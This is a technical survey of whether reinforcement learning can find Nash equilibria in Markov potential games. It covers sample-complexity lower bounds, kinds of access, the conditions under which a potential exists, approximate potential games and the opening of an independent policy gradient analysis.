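# Can reinforcement learning find Nash equilibria in Markov potential games? Algorithms and sample complexity

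## Markov games, Nash equilibria and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior. Theorists model a single learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends this model to several learners, called players. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. The players act simultaneously in a shared state, and the state and their joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Researchers have used Markov games to model wireless networks, road traffic and energy markets.

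The standard notion of a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In general Markov games, finding even an approximate equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players. In Markov potential games, learning algorithms can do it with polynomially many. These games have a potential, a single function of all players' policies that changes by exactly the amount a player gains or loses when it alone changes policy. The number of samples needed depends heavily on what counts as a sample.

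### The game and its values

Song, Mei and Bai (2022) study episodic Markov games in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. The game has $m$ players and $S$ states, and player $i$ has $A_i$ actions. Play starts in a fixed state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$, all players see the state $s_h$ and choose a joint action $a_h=(a_{h,1},\dots,a_{h,m})$. Player $i$ then receives a reward $r_{h,i}(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. After step $H$, the game starts again from $s_1$.

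The discounted form has no last step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma=0.99$ behaves roughly like an episode of 100 steps. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) uses this form, with costs in place of rewards. In its example, the players own computing jobs, each action sends a job to some machine, and the state records the condition or load of the machines. A job's delay depends on where the other players send theirs, and current choices affect later queues.

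A policy for player $i$ gives, in each state, a probability $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ for each of its own actions (in the episodic form, one such table per step). A product policy is a set of policies, one per player, from which the players draw independently, so that $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. The value of a product policy to player $i$ is its expected total reward:

$$V_i^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{h,i}(s_h,a_h)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad V_i^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

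In the discounted form the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. A best response of player $i$ is a policy that maximises its value while $\pi_{-i}$ stays put, and the Nash gap is the largest gain that any one player could still make by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{i}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$

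A product policy with a gap of zero is a Nash equilibrium, and one with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

The units of $\varepsilon$ matter when comparing bounds. Song and colleagues allow a total reward of up to $H$, whereas Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, scale each reward to at most $1/H$ in absolute value, so that totals stay between −1 and 1. The same $\varepsilon$ is therefore stricter under the first convention, and this difference in scaling accounts for some of the powers of $H$ that separate published bounds.

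Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the time. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a different proof for a wider class of games. It shows that equilibria are exactly the points at which gradient steps by all the players leave the policies unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists. A game may have many equilibria with different values for the players, so an algorithm that provably finds an equilibrium may well find a poor one.

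### The decision problem that one player faces

Suppose that every player except $i$ keeps its policy fixed. The others' actions are then just another source of randomness, and since that randomness depends only on the current state, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, call it the averaged decision process. Its rewards and transitions are averages over what the others do:

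$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The averaged Q-value is the long-run counterpart: what player $i$ can expect if it takes action $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returns to its current policy. In the discounted form it satisfies

$$\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

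This is the standard equation for Q-values in a single-player problem, so everything known about such problems applies as long as $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed. In particular, player $i$ has a best response that depends only on the current state.

For example, suppose two job owners each choose between machines A and B. An owner alone on a machine earns 1, and owners who share one earn 0.4 each. If the second owner picks A with probability 0.7, averaging over that choice gives the first owner an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 for A and 0.82 for B. Suppose also that machine A breaks down with probability 0.5 when both use it and 0.1 when one does. If the first owner picks A, the probability of a breakdown is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The first owner doesn't need to know any of these figures or see which machine the other owner picks, because each reward the first owner gets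 from trying A is a random draw with mean 0.58.

This makes independent learning possible. Each player updates from the state, its own actions and its own rewards, without messages from the others, and the data it collects are valid samples of its averaged process. But that process changes when the other owner learns too. If the second owner drops its probability of choosing A from 0.7 to 0.2, the first owner's averaged rewards become 0.88 for A and 0.52 for B, which reverses the ranking of the two machines even though the machines have not changed. As *Gradient play in stochastic games* stresses, the averaged process is well defined only while the other policies stay fixed, and data collected before a change come from a process that no longer exists.

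### Why general games are out of reach

Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have 1,048,576. A learner that tries every joint action needs at least one sample for each, so its sample count grows exponentially with the number of players. A series of lower bounds showed that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general when learning Nash equilibria, even though a product policy for twenty two-action players takes only twenty numbers per state to write down. These bounds already apply to games with one state and one step, where a Markov game is simply a table of payoffs.

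These bounds use the query model, in which an algorithm submits a joint action to a black box, receives every player's payoff, and can compute without limit between queries. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) proved that exponentially many queries are necessary, even for randomised algorithms that succeed only with exponentially small probability. The proof starts from a path along the corners of a high-dimensional cube, whose end is hard to find by inspecting one corner at a time. Babichenko encodes the path in a continuous function whose fixed points lie at the path's end, then builds a game whose approximate equilibria reveal approximate fixed points of the function. An algorithm that found approximate equilibria with few queries could therefore be used to find the end of the path by inspecting few corners.

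For a constant $\varepsilon$, this theorem covers only well-supported equilibria, in which every action a player uses must be nearly optimal. An ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium is weaker, since a player may put a little probability on a bad action. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a bound of $2^{\Omega(m/\log m)}$ queries for the ordinary kind. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, raised it to $2^{\Omega(m)}$, which matches the number of queries needed to read a whole two-action table, up to the constant in the exponent. According to *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), Rubinstein's bound holds even if a constant fraction of the players may gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

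Song and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning. In a one-step game with deterministic rewards, a query is equivalent to an episode, so no algorithm can learn ε-Nash equilibria in all Markov games with a number of episodes polynomial in $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The best upper bound they cite for general Markov games is $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes up to logarithmic factors, which includes the product of all the action counts.

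The lower bounds describe how the number of queries grows with the number of players, and their constants are tiny. In Babichenko's theorem for two-action games, the exponent is $m/22{,}170$ and $\varepsilon$ is one fourteen-millionth, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a game with ten players. The bounds are also worst-case results over arbitrary payoff tables. Babichenko cites a result of Goldberg and Roth showing that games with a short description need only polynomially many queries. The difficulty comes from the lack of structure, so classes of games with more structure may still be tractable.

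Weaker equilibrium notions avoid the obstacle without assuming any special structure in the game. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by deviating after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Song and colleagues learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and a correlated equilibrium in about $H^6S\max_i A_i^2/\varepsilon^2$. Concurrent work by Chi Jin and colleagues needs one factor of $H$ less for correlated equilibria. These bounds depend on the largest single action count instead of the product of all players' action counts.

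This is much easier because, in a one-step game, each player only needs to run a no-regret algorithm, one whose average reward falls short of that of the best fixed action in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero. The joint play, averaged over rounds, then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an average of product policies is usually not a product policy, so the players need a shared signal to select which round to re-enact. If a coarse correlated equilibrium were a product policy, it would be a Nash equilibrium, and the exponential bound would apply again.

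Foster and colleagues show that in an unknown Markov game with $m$ players and several steps, any algorithm needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ episodes to produce a sequence of product policies, in which players randomize independently, with vanishing regret for every player. This holds even if one central program controls all the players. Methods that learn coarse correlated equilibria from far fewer episodes avoid this lower bound because they use shared random bits to assemble their output, even if only at the end.

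### Four kinds of access

Theorems about learning in games differ widely in what they assume the players can find out. The assumptions in work on Markov potential games fall into four kinds of access.

| Access | What the learner receives | What the bound counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | The true gradient of each player's value, or its true averaged Q-values, at the current policies | Policy updates (iteration complexity) |
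| Generative model | A random next state for any state and joint action it asks for | Calls to the simulator, that is, state transitions |
| Episodes with policies held fixed | States, own actions and own rewards from play during which nobody updates | Episodes, or the transitions within them |
| One continuing stream | One reward per time step, while all the policies keep changing | Time steps |

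Assuming exact gradients removes sampling error, leaving only the question of whether simultaneous updates by many players converge, and how fast. This is a strong assumption because computing exact gradients can be expensive in itself. For twenty players with two actions each, a single averaged reward is a sum over the 524,288 joint actions of the other nineteen. One "iteration" can therefore include the enumeration that learning was meant to avoid.

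With a generative model, the learner again works from noisy samples but does not need to explore. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, so no state is hard to reach. In a game, each query specifies a joint action, so someone has to set every player's move. This makes the approach better suited to training in simulation than to rivals competing in a market.

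Learning from played episodes is closer to usual reinforcement learning. The players keep their policies fixed for a batch of play, so that each averaged process stays the same long enough to estimate, and then all update together. Song and colleagues define an episode as $H$ steps followed by a reset, while Etesami defines it as a stretch of play without resets that lasts until every state has been visited a prescribed number of times. The second kind can take very long if some state is rarely visited, so episode counts under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

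In the continuing stream, the game never resets or pauses. At each step, every player sees one cost and updates its policy only in the current state. Etesami proves that the average Nash gap then falls as $T^{-2/15}$ with the number of steps $T$, down to a floor that depends on the game. Above that floor, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7.5}$ steps. This is slow, but it is the first explicit rate under these conditions.

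Separately, learning methods differ in how they use their data. A model-based method first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then plans as if the estimates were correct. A model-free method updates policies or values directly from the sampled play.

The number of updates or samples a method needs can vary greatly with the kind of access it has to the game. Barakat and colleagues analyse a policy gradient algorithm, in which every player repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own value, on a class of games that contains Markov potential games. With exact gradients, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. With a generative model, it needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, because each of the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates uses about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ simulated trajectories to estimate a gradient. With trajectories from the players' own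 current policies, it needs $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples. Ignoring constants, for $\varepsilon=0.1$ these rates give 100 updates, 10,000 samples and 100,000 samples respectively. *Gradient play in stochastic games*, an earlier analysis, gives a wider gap, with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples.

An iteration bound of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ can be compared with a sample bound of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ only after working out how many samples each iteration uses. Sample counts can also leave something out. The $\varepsilon^{-4}$ bound of Barakat and colleagues is the product of the number of updates, the trajectories per estimate and the length of a trajectory, but their method runs a separate batch of trajectories for every state and every action of every player. The bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is still correct, but the total number of samples is larger by a factor that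 grows with the size of the game.

### Which policy the guarantee covers

A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(T)}$, and a theorem may promise something about the last of them, about their average quality or only about the best. Much of the literature on potential games bounds the Nash regret. Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, define it as the Nash gap averaged over the policies played during learning:

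$$\text{Nash-Regret}(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Gap}\big(\pi^{(t)}\big).$$

Some papers instead report the sum of the gaps over all $T$ rounds. Etesami cites a method whose summed regret grows as $T^{4/5}$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average gap of order $T^{-1/5}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rounds.

A last-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of $\pi^{(T)}$, the players' policy when learning stops. An average guarantee bounds the Nash regret, so a policy picked uniformly at random from all rounds has a small expected gap, and at least half of the policies have a gap of at most twice the Nash regret. A best-iterate guarantee shows only that some policy along the way was close to equilibrium. Each guarantee implies the next at the same rate, provided that the last-iterate bound holds at every stopping time, but the converses are false. For example, if the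 first 99 policies have a gap of 0 and the hundredth has a gap of 1, the Nash regret is 0.01 but the final policy is far from equilibrium.

A best-iterate guarantee also does not identify which policy is the approximate equilibrium. Checking a candidate requires estimating how much each player could gain by deviating from it, which takes more samples. An average guarantee is easier to use because the players can agree on a random round and all return to their policies from that round, which still form a product policy. However, a small Nash regret does not guarantee that averaging the policies themselves gives an approximate equilibrium.

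*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-iterate and average convergence can have very different rates, although these distinctions matter little for many algorithms and researchers have often treated the two as nearly the same. The result concerns optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, in two-player zero-sum games with two actions each and an equilibrium that uses both actions. Across all such games, the smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, but the average gap cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than $1/\log T$, and the last gap has no guaranteed rate. In the hard examples, the players stay far from equilibrium for a long unbroken block of rounds, which keeps the average gap large but does not affect the smallest one. Because these games are zero-sum,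 the result does not show that algorithms for potential games behave this badly.

For potential games, guarantees usually bound the gap averaged over the run. With exact gradients, Barakat and colleagues prove that the current policy's gap tends to zero, but the rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates applies to the average gap. Their $\varepsilon^{-4}$ bound for the generative model also applies to the average gap.

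## What makes a Markov game a potential game

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996, for games with a single step. Suppose that player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(a)$ when the players choose the joint action $a$. The game is an exact potential game if some function $\phi$ of the joint action satisfies

$$u_i(a')-u_i(a)=\phi(a')-\phi(a)$$

for every player $i$ and any two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in what player $i$ does. One function then describes everyone's incentives, even if the players' payoffs differ. It need not equal any player's payoff or the sum of all payoffs.

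The standard examples are congestion games. Each player picks one or more resources, such as roads or machines, and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that all such games have a potential. It is the sum of what each player would receive on arrival if the players arrived one by one. The order of arrival doesn't affect this sum, so any player who switches can be treated as the last to arrive, and the sum then changes by exactly what that player gains. In the earlier example of two job owners, an owner alone on a machine earns 1 and owners who share one earn 0.4 each. The potential is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 when they share and 1 + 1 = 2 when they don't. An owner who leaves a shared machine for an empty one gains 0.6, and the potential also rises by 0.6. The owners' combined earnings rise by 1.2, so the sum of payoffs is not a potential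 here. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every exact potential game is equivalent to a congestion game.

They also gave a test for whether a potential exists. If the players change their actions one at a time until everyone is back at their starting action, a potential would return to its starting value, so the gains of the players who moved must add up to zero. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whoever is losing can gain 2 by turning their coin over. After four such moves both coins are back where they started, but the gains add up to 8, so the game has no potential.

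### The equation on values

In a Markov game, policies take the place of actions and long-run values take the place of payoffs. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy, for each starting state $s$, such that

$$V_i^{\pi'}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi_s(\pi')-\Phi_s(\pi)$$

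for every player $i$, every starting state and any two product policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in player $i$'s policy. Rearranging the equation shows that $V_i^\pi(s)-\Phi_s(\pi)$ stays the same whatever player $i$ does. An equivalent definition is therefore that every player's value splits into two parts,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi_s(\pi)+U_{i,s}(\pi_{-i}),$$

where the first part is common to all players and the second, the dummy term, depends only on the policies of the others.

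If the first state comes from a distribution $\rho$, averaging the equation over $\rho$ gives a single potential $\Phi_\rho$. Requiring only this averaged equation is a weaker condition, because a game can satisfy it even if the players play matching pennies in a state they can never reach from $\rho$. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires a potential for the rewards at each step. The averaged equation then follows in the paper's class of games, where no player's actions affect another player's state.

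Some definitions ask for more than the equation on values. *Gradient play in stochastic games* requires the potential to be a discounted total in its own right,

$$\Phi_\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

for some function $\phi$ of the current state and joint action. Of its main results, only the theorem on which equilibria are stable relies on this extra requirement. Etesami calls the same property a state-wise potential structure and uses it to obtain sharper bounds.

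Markov potential games have looser versions, as one-step potential games do. In a weighted potential game, the change in the potential is a fixed positive multiple of the deviating player's gain, and the multiple may differ between players. In an ordinal potential game, the change in the potential only has to have the same sign as the gain.

### A maximum of the potential is an equilibrium

The potential is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of policies, so some product policy $\pi^*$ maximises $\Phi_\rho$. If one player deviates from $\pi^*$, that player's value changes by the same amount as the potential, which cannot rise. No player can therefore gain by deviating alone, so $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. By the same argument, a product policy whose potential is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

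This proves that $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium when play starts from $\rho$. If $\rho$ gives every state a positive probability, $\pi^*$ is also an equilibrium from each state separately. Player $i$'s averaged decision process has a policy that is best from every state. If player $i$ did worse than that policy from any state, player $i$'s average value over $\rho$ would also be lower, so $\pi^*$ would not be an equilibrium from $\rho$.

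At least one equilibrium is also deterministic, meaning that no player randomizes. Leonardos and colleagues prove this by removing the randomness from $\pi^*$ one player at a time. Player 1's averaged decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. Player 1 was already playing a best response, so switching to this policy changes neither its value nor the potential. The new product policy therefore still maximises the potential and is still an equilibrium. The switch may change what the other players earn, and in a general game it could give them a reason to deviate. Here it can't, because the potential is still at its maximum. The same step then works for player 2 and each remaining player, until nobody randomizes. No such argument could work for all games, since matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium.

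The proof does not provide a practical way to find the potential's maximum. In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that the potential can be non-concave, and that a global search for its maximum would require a known model and central coordination. Checking every deterministic policy is feasible only in tiny games, because the number of policies grows exponentially with both the number of states and the number of players.

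### Equilibria that are far from the best

The converse is false: an equilibrium need not maximise the potential. At an equilibrium no player can raise the potential alone, but two players who move together may still be able to. A game with one state, one step and two players is enough to show this. Both players receive 1 if they both choose A, 0.5 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, each of them expects

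$$V(p,q)=pq+\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q).$$

Since the players share this value, it is itself a potential. If player 2 chooses A with probability $q$, player 1 expects $q$ from A and $(1-q)/2$ from B, so A is better when $q$ is above 1/3 and B is better when it is below. The same holds for player 2, so there are three equilibria: both players choose A and earn 1, both choose B and earn 0.5, or each chooses A with probability 1/3, in which case both actions have an expected payoff of 1/3.

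The equilibrium at (B,B) has half the value of the best one. A player who switches to A alone reduces their reward from 0.5 to 0, and switching helps only if the other player chooses A with probability above 1/3. The mixed equilibrium has an even lower value. If the players change their probabilities of choosing A by $x$ and $y$ from this equilibrium, the value changes by $1.5xy$, so a change by one player has no effect, while an increase of 0.1 by both adds 0.015. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of the potential, which affects where gradient ascent ends up.

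An equilibrium's reward can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best reward. If the reward for (B,B) were 0.01, both players choosing B would still be an equilibrium, with one hundredth of the best reward. More states can also mean more equilibria. *Gradient play in stochastic games* describes a game in which two players choose between two social networks and are rewarded only when they are in the same one. The state is the network each player is in. The paper reports 13 strict equilibria, found numerically, in which any player who deviates alone is worse off.

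Even the global maximum of the potential can be bad for everyone if the players' rewards differ. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the other loses 3. Betraying raises a player's reward by 1 whatever the other does, so the number of players who betray is a potential. It is highest when both betray, and each then loses twice as much as if both had cooperated.

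Economists and computer scientists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, which Zhang and colleagues define as the total welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest achievable welfare. Leonardos and colleagues left open in 2021 how to bound it for Markov potential games. Zhang and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023, for games in which each player has a local state that only its own actions affect and chooses its actions from that local state alone. Let $v(s,a)$ be the welfare in one step. They assume that for some $\lambda>0$ and $\mu\ge 0$, and for any two situations $(s,a)$ and $(s^*,a^*)$,

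$$\sum_i\big[r_i(s,a)-r_i(s_i^*,s_{-i},a_i^*,a_{-i})\big]\le(1+\mu)\,v(s,a)-\lambda\,v(s^*,a^*).$$

The price of anarchy is then at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$. To see why, let the first situation come from equilibrium play and the second from optimal play. No player gains by switching alone to its part of the optimal policy, so the left side, summed over the steps and averaged, is at least zero. Therefore $(1+\mu)$ times the equilibrium welfare is at least $\lambda$ times the optimal welfare. If the shared reward in the two-player example counts as welfare, the condition holds with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=3$, which guarantees that every equilibrium achieves at least a quarter of the optimal welfare, and the worst one achieves a third.

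A Markov game can have a poor equilibrium even when each step, taken by itself, has only good ones. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-step game with two players and a shared reward, in which the worst equilibrium of each step achieves at least half of that step's optimum. The first move determines the rest, so the game reduces to one choice between A and B. The players receive a total of 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. In the worst equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 3/4, and the expected total is 7/4, which is 7/16 of the optimum.

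### Why a potential in every state is not enough

Any game in which all players receive the same rewards is a Markov potential game, with their common value as the potential. A Markov game whose rewards form a potential game in each state is not necessarily a Markov potential game without further assumptions. *Stochastic Potential Games* (2020) starts from a condition of this kind on the stage game, meaning the one-step game that the players face in a given state.

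If every state has a potential $\phi$, the rewards have the form $r_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+u_i(s,a_{-i})$, and a player's value is

$$V_i^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})\Big].$$

The first sum is the same for all players. Player $i$ has no influence on the second sum in a one-step game, but it does over many steps because its actions affect which states come up.

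A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a two-state example. In state 0, player 1 receives 2 and player 2 receives nothing, and in state 1 the rewards are swapped. The current actions don't affect the current rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. Each player chooses action 0 or 1, and the state flips if their actions differ and stays the same if they match, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. If both used deterministic policies, either player could predict the other's action and choose the next state. Player 1 prefers state 0 and player 2 prefers state 1, so at least one of them could do better by changing policy. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium and cannot be a Markov potential game.

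The rewards need not differ between states. *Gradient play in stochastic games* repeats the prisoner's dilemma above, with a state that records whether both players cooperated in the previous round. The closed-loop test shows that this repeated game has no potential. The loop uses three policies: always betray, always cooperate, and a conditional policy that cooperates only if both players cooperated last time. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and play starts in the cooperative state. At the start of the loop, player 1 always betrays and player 2 follows the conditional policy.

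| Move | Value to the mover before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adopts the conditional policy | −38 | −20 | 18 |
| Player 2 switches to always cooperating | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Player 1 returns to always betraying | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Player 2 returns to the conditional policy | −60 | −41 | 19 |

Both players have returned to their starting policies, but their gains add up to 57 instead of zero. In the one-step dilemma, a player always gains by betraying. In the repeated game, player 2's later actions depend on a state that player 1 can influence, so player 1 does better by cooperating against the conditional policy and by betraying against unconditional cooperation.

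There are obstacles besides conflict over states. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They choose action 0 in the first state with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Play stays in that state as long as both choose action 0 and otherwise moves permanently to a second state. Each player's value contains its dummy term divided by $1-\gamma pq$. Because this denominator depends on both policies, the value does not split into a common part and a part that the player cannot influence.

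A Markov game can also have a potential overall even if some of its states do not. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game that begins with a constant-sum contest, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the next step, each player receives the other's reward from the contest, multiplied by $1/\gamma$ to offset the discounting. Both players therefore collect the same discounted total over the two steps, and neither benefits from winning the contest. If the remaining states are potential games and the players' actions do not affect when the contest returns, the whole game is a Markov potential game.

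### Conditions that are enough

The simplest remedy is to require that actions don't affect the next state. How often the players visit each state then doesn't depend on their policies, so player $i$ cannot change the second sum above. Both Leonardos et al. and *Gradient play in stochastic games* prove that a potential in every state is then sufficient. But such a game is little more than a series of one-step games that the players face in a random order.

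Leonardos and colleagues also allow actions to affect the state if a player's own policy does not change the total of the dummy terms that player collects. This holds, for instance, when all players share the same reward apart from a constant for each player. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition. Its dummy term is the same function in both states, but it depends on the other player's action, which depends on the state.

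The rewards can take a more general form if each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and its policy depends only on that state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that the game is then a potential game if the rewards have the form $r_i=\phi(s,a)+\psi_i(s_{-i},a_{-i})$. Player $i$ cannot change the probabilities of the others' states and actions, so it cannot change the expected total of $\psi_i$. One application is medium access control, in which devices share a communication channel. The restriction on policies is essential, because players who could observe one another's states could react to them, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues call this restriction a major limitation, since real players may well see what their neighbors are doing.

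Recent work extends this approach. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses the same kind of condition for players who do not fully observe the state, and gives demand-response markets, where electricity users adjust their consumption, as a practical example. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) models traffic as flows of travellers. It proves that, under a further assumption, potentials for the separate stages are enough if a traveller's next state can depend on their own action but not on how the other travellers distribute themselves.

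### Games that almost have a potential

These conditions are restrictive, and Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, note a lack of real-world examples that provably meet the definition. They relax it by letting the equation hold with an error of at most $\alpha$:

$$\Big|\big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)-V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\big]-\big[\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\Big|\le\alpha.$$

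A game's α is the infimum of the error over a broad class of bounded, continuous functions, and Guo and colleagues prove that some function in the class attains it. A Markov potential game has α = 0. A product policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum of $\Phi_s$ in every state is an $(\alpha+\varepsilon)$-Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that gained more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$ would have to raise the potential by more than $\varepsilon$.

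Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is a Markov α-potential game for some α, because even a constant function satisfies the inequality if α is twice the largest possible absolute value. The classification is therefore useful only when α is small compared with the game's values. The closed-loop test gives a lower bound on α. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, four moves produce total gains of 57 while the potential returns to its starting value, so the error in at least one move, and therefore α, is at least 57/4 = 14.25. Since all values in this game lie between −60 and 0, maximising its approximate potential would guarantee very little.

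Guo and colleagues derive upper bounds on α for two more promising classes. In a perturbed team game, each player's reward is a common reward plus a small individual deviation, and the bound grows with the size of the deviations. If no deviation exceeds $\kappa$ in absolute value, its discounted total lies within $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ of zero, so using the common value as the potential gives an error of at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this error bound is 2, while discounted common rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100.

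The other class is Markov congestion games, in which every state is a congestion game and the next state depends on how heavily the players use each resource. The bound on α is proportional to the number of states, the number of resources and the sensitivity of the transitions to usage, and inversely proportional to the number of players $N$. If usage does not affect the transitions, α is zero, consistent with the condition that actions must not influence the state. One player among many barely affects total usage, but Guo and colleagues also scale each player's reward by $1/N$. The bound therefore shrinks no faster than the rewards, and adding players does not by itself improve the approximation relative to what a player can earn.

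Both bounds come from one candidate potential, so the true α may be much smaller. For one-step games, a linear program finds the closest potential. For Markov games, the inequality must hold for every policy, so Guo and colleagues formulate a linear program with infinitely many constraints. They use it to compute tighter numerical estimates. Etesami has since shown that congestion games in which each resource has its own state that changes independently, such as machines that wear out separately, are also Markov α-potential games.

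## Why following one's own gradient leads to equilibrium

When each player in a Markov potential game runs policy gradient on its own value, the separate improvements all raise the same potential function, and the players don't need to know what that function is. In a general game, these improvements can undo one another, and play may never settle.

Suppose that every player knows its exact gradient before each update. The only cost is then the number of updates.

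### One gradient for everyone

How a change of policy affects a player's value depends on how often the players visit each state. Write

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\big(\mu_0(s)+\gamma\,\mu_1(s)+\gamma^2\mu_2(s)+\cdots\big)$$

for the share of discounted time that the players spend in state $s$, where $\mu_t(s)$ is the probability that they are in that state after $t$ steps of following $\pi$. Player $i$'s gradient then has one entry for each state and each of its own actions:

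$$\frac{\partial V_i^\pi}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

An entry is large if the players often visit the state and the action does well there on average. After a step along the gradient, the new numbers may no longer be probabilities, so the player moves to the nearest policy. This last operation is a projection, and the whole update is

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^{(t)}+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi^{(t)}}\big),$$

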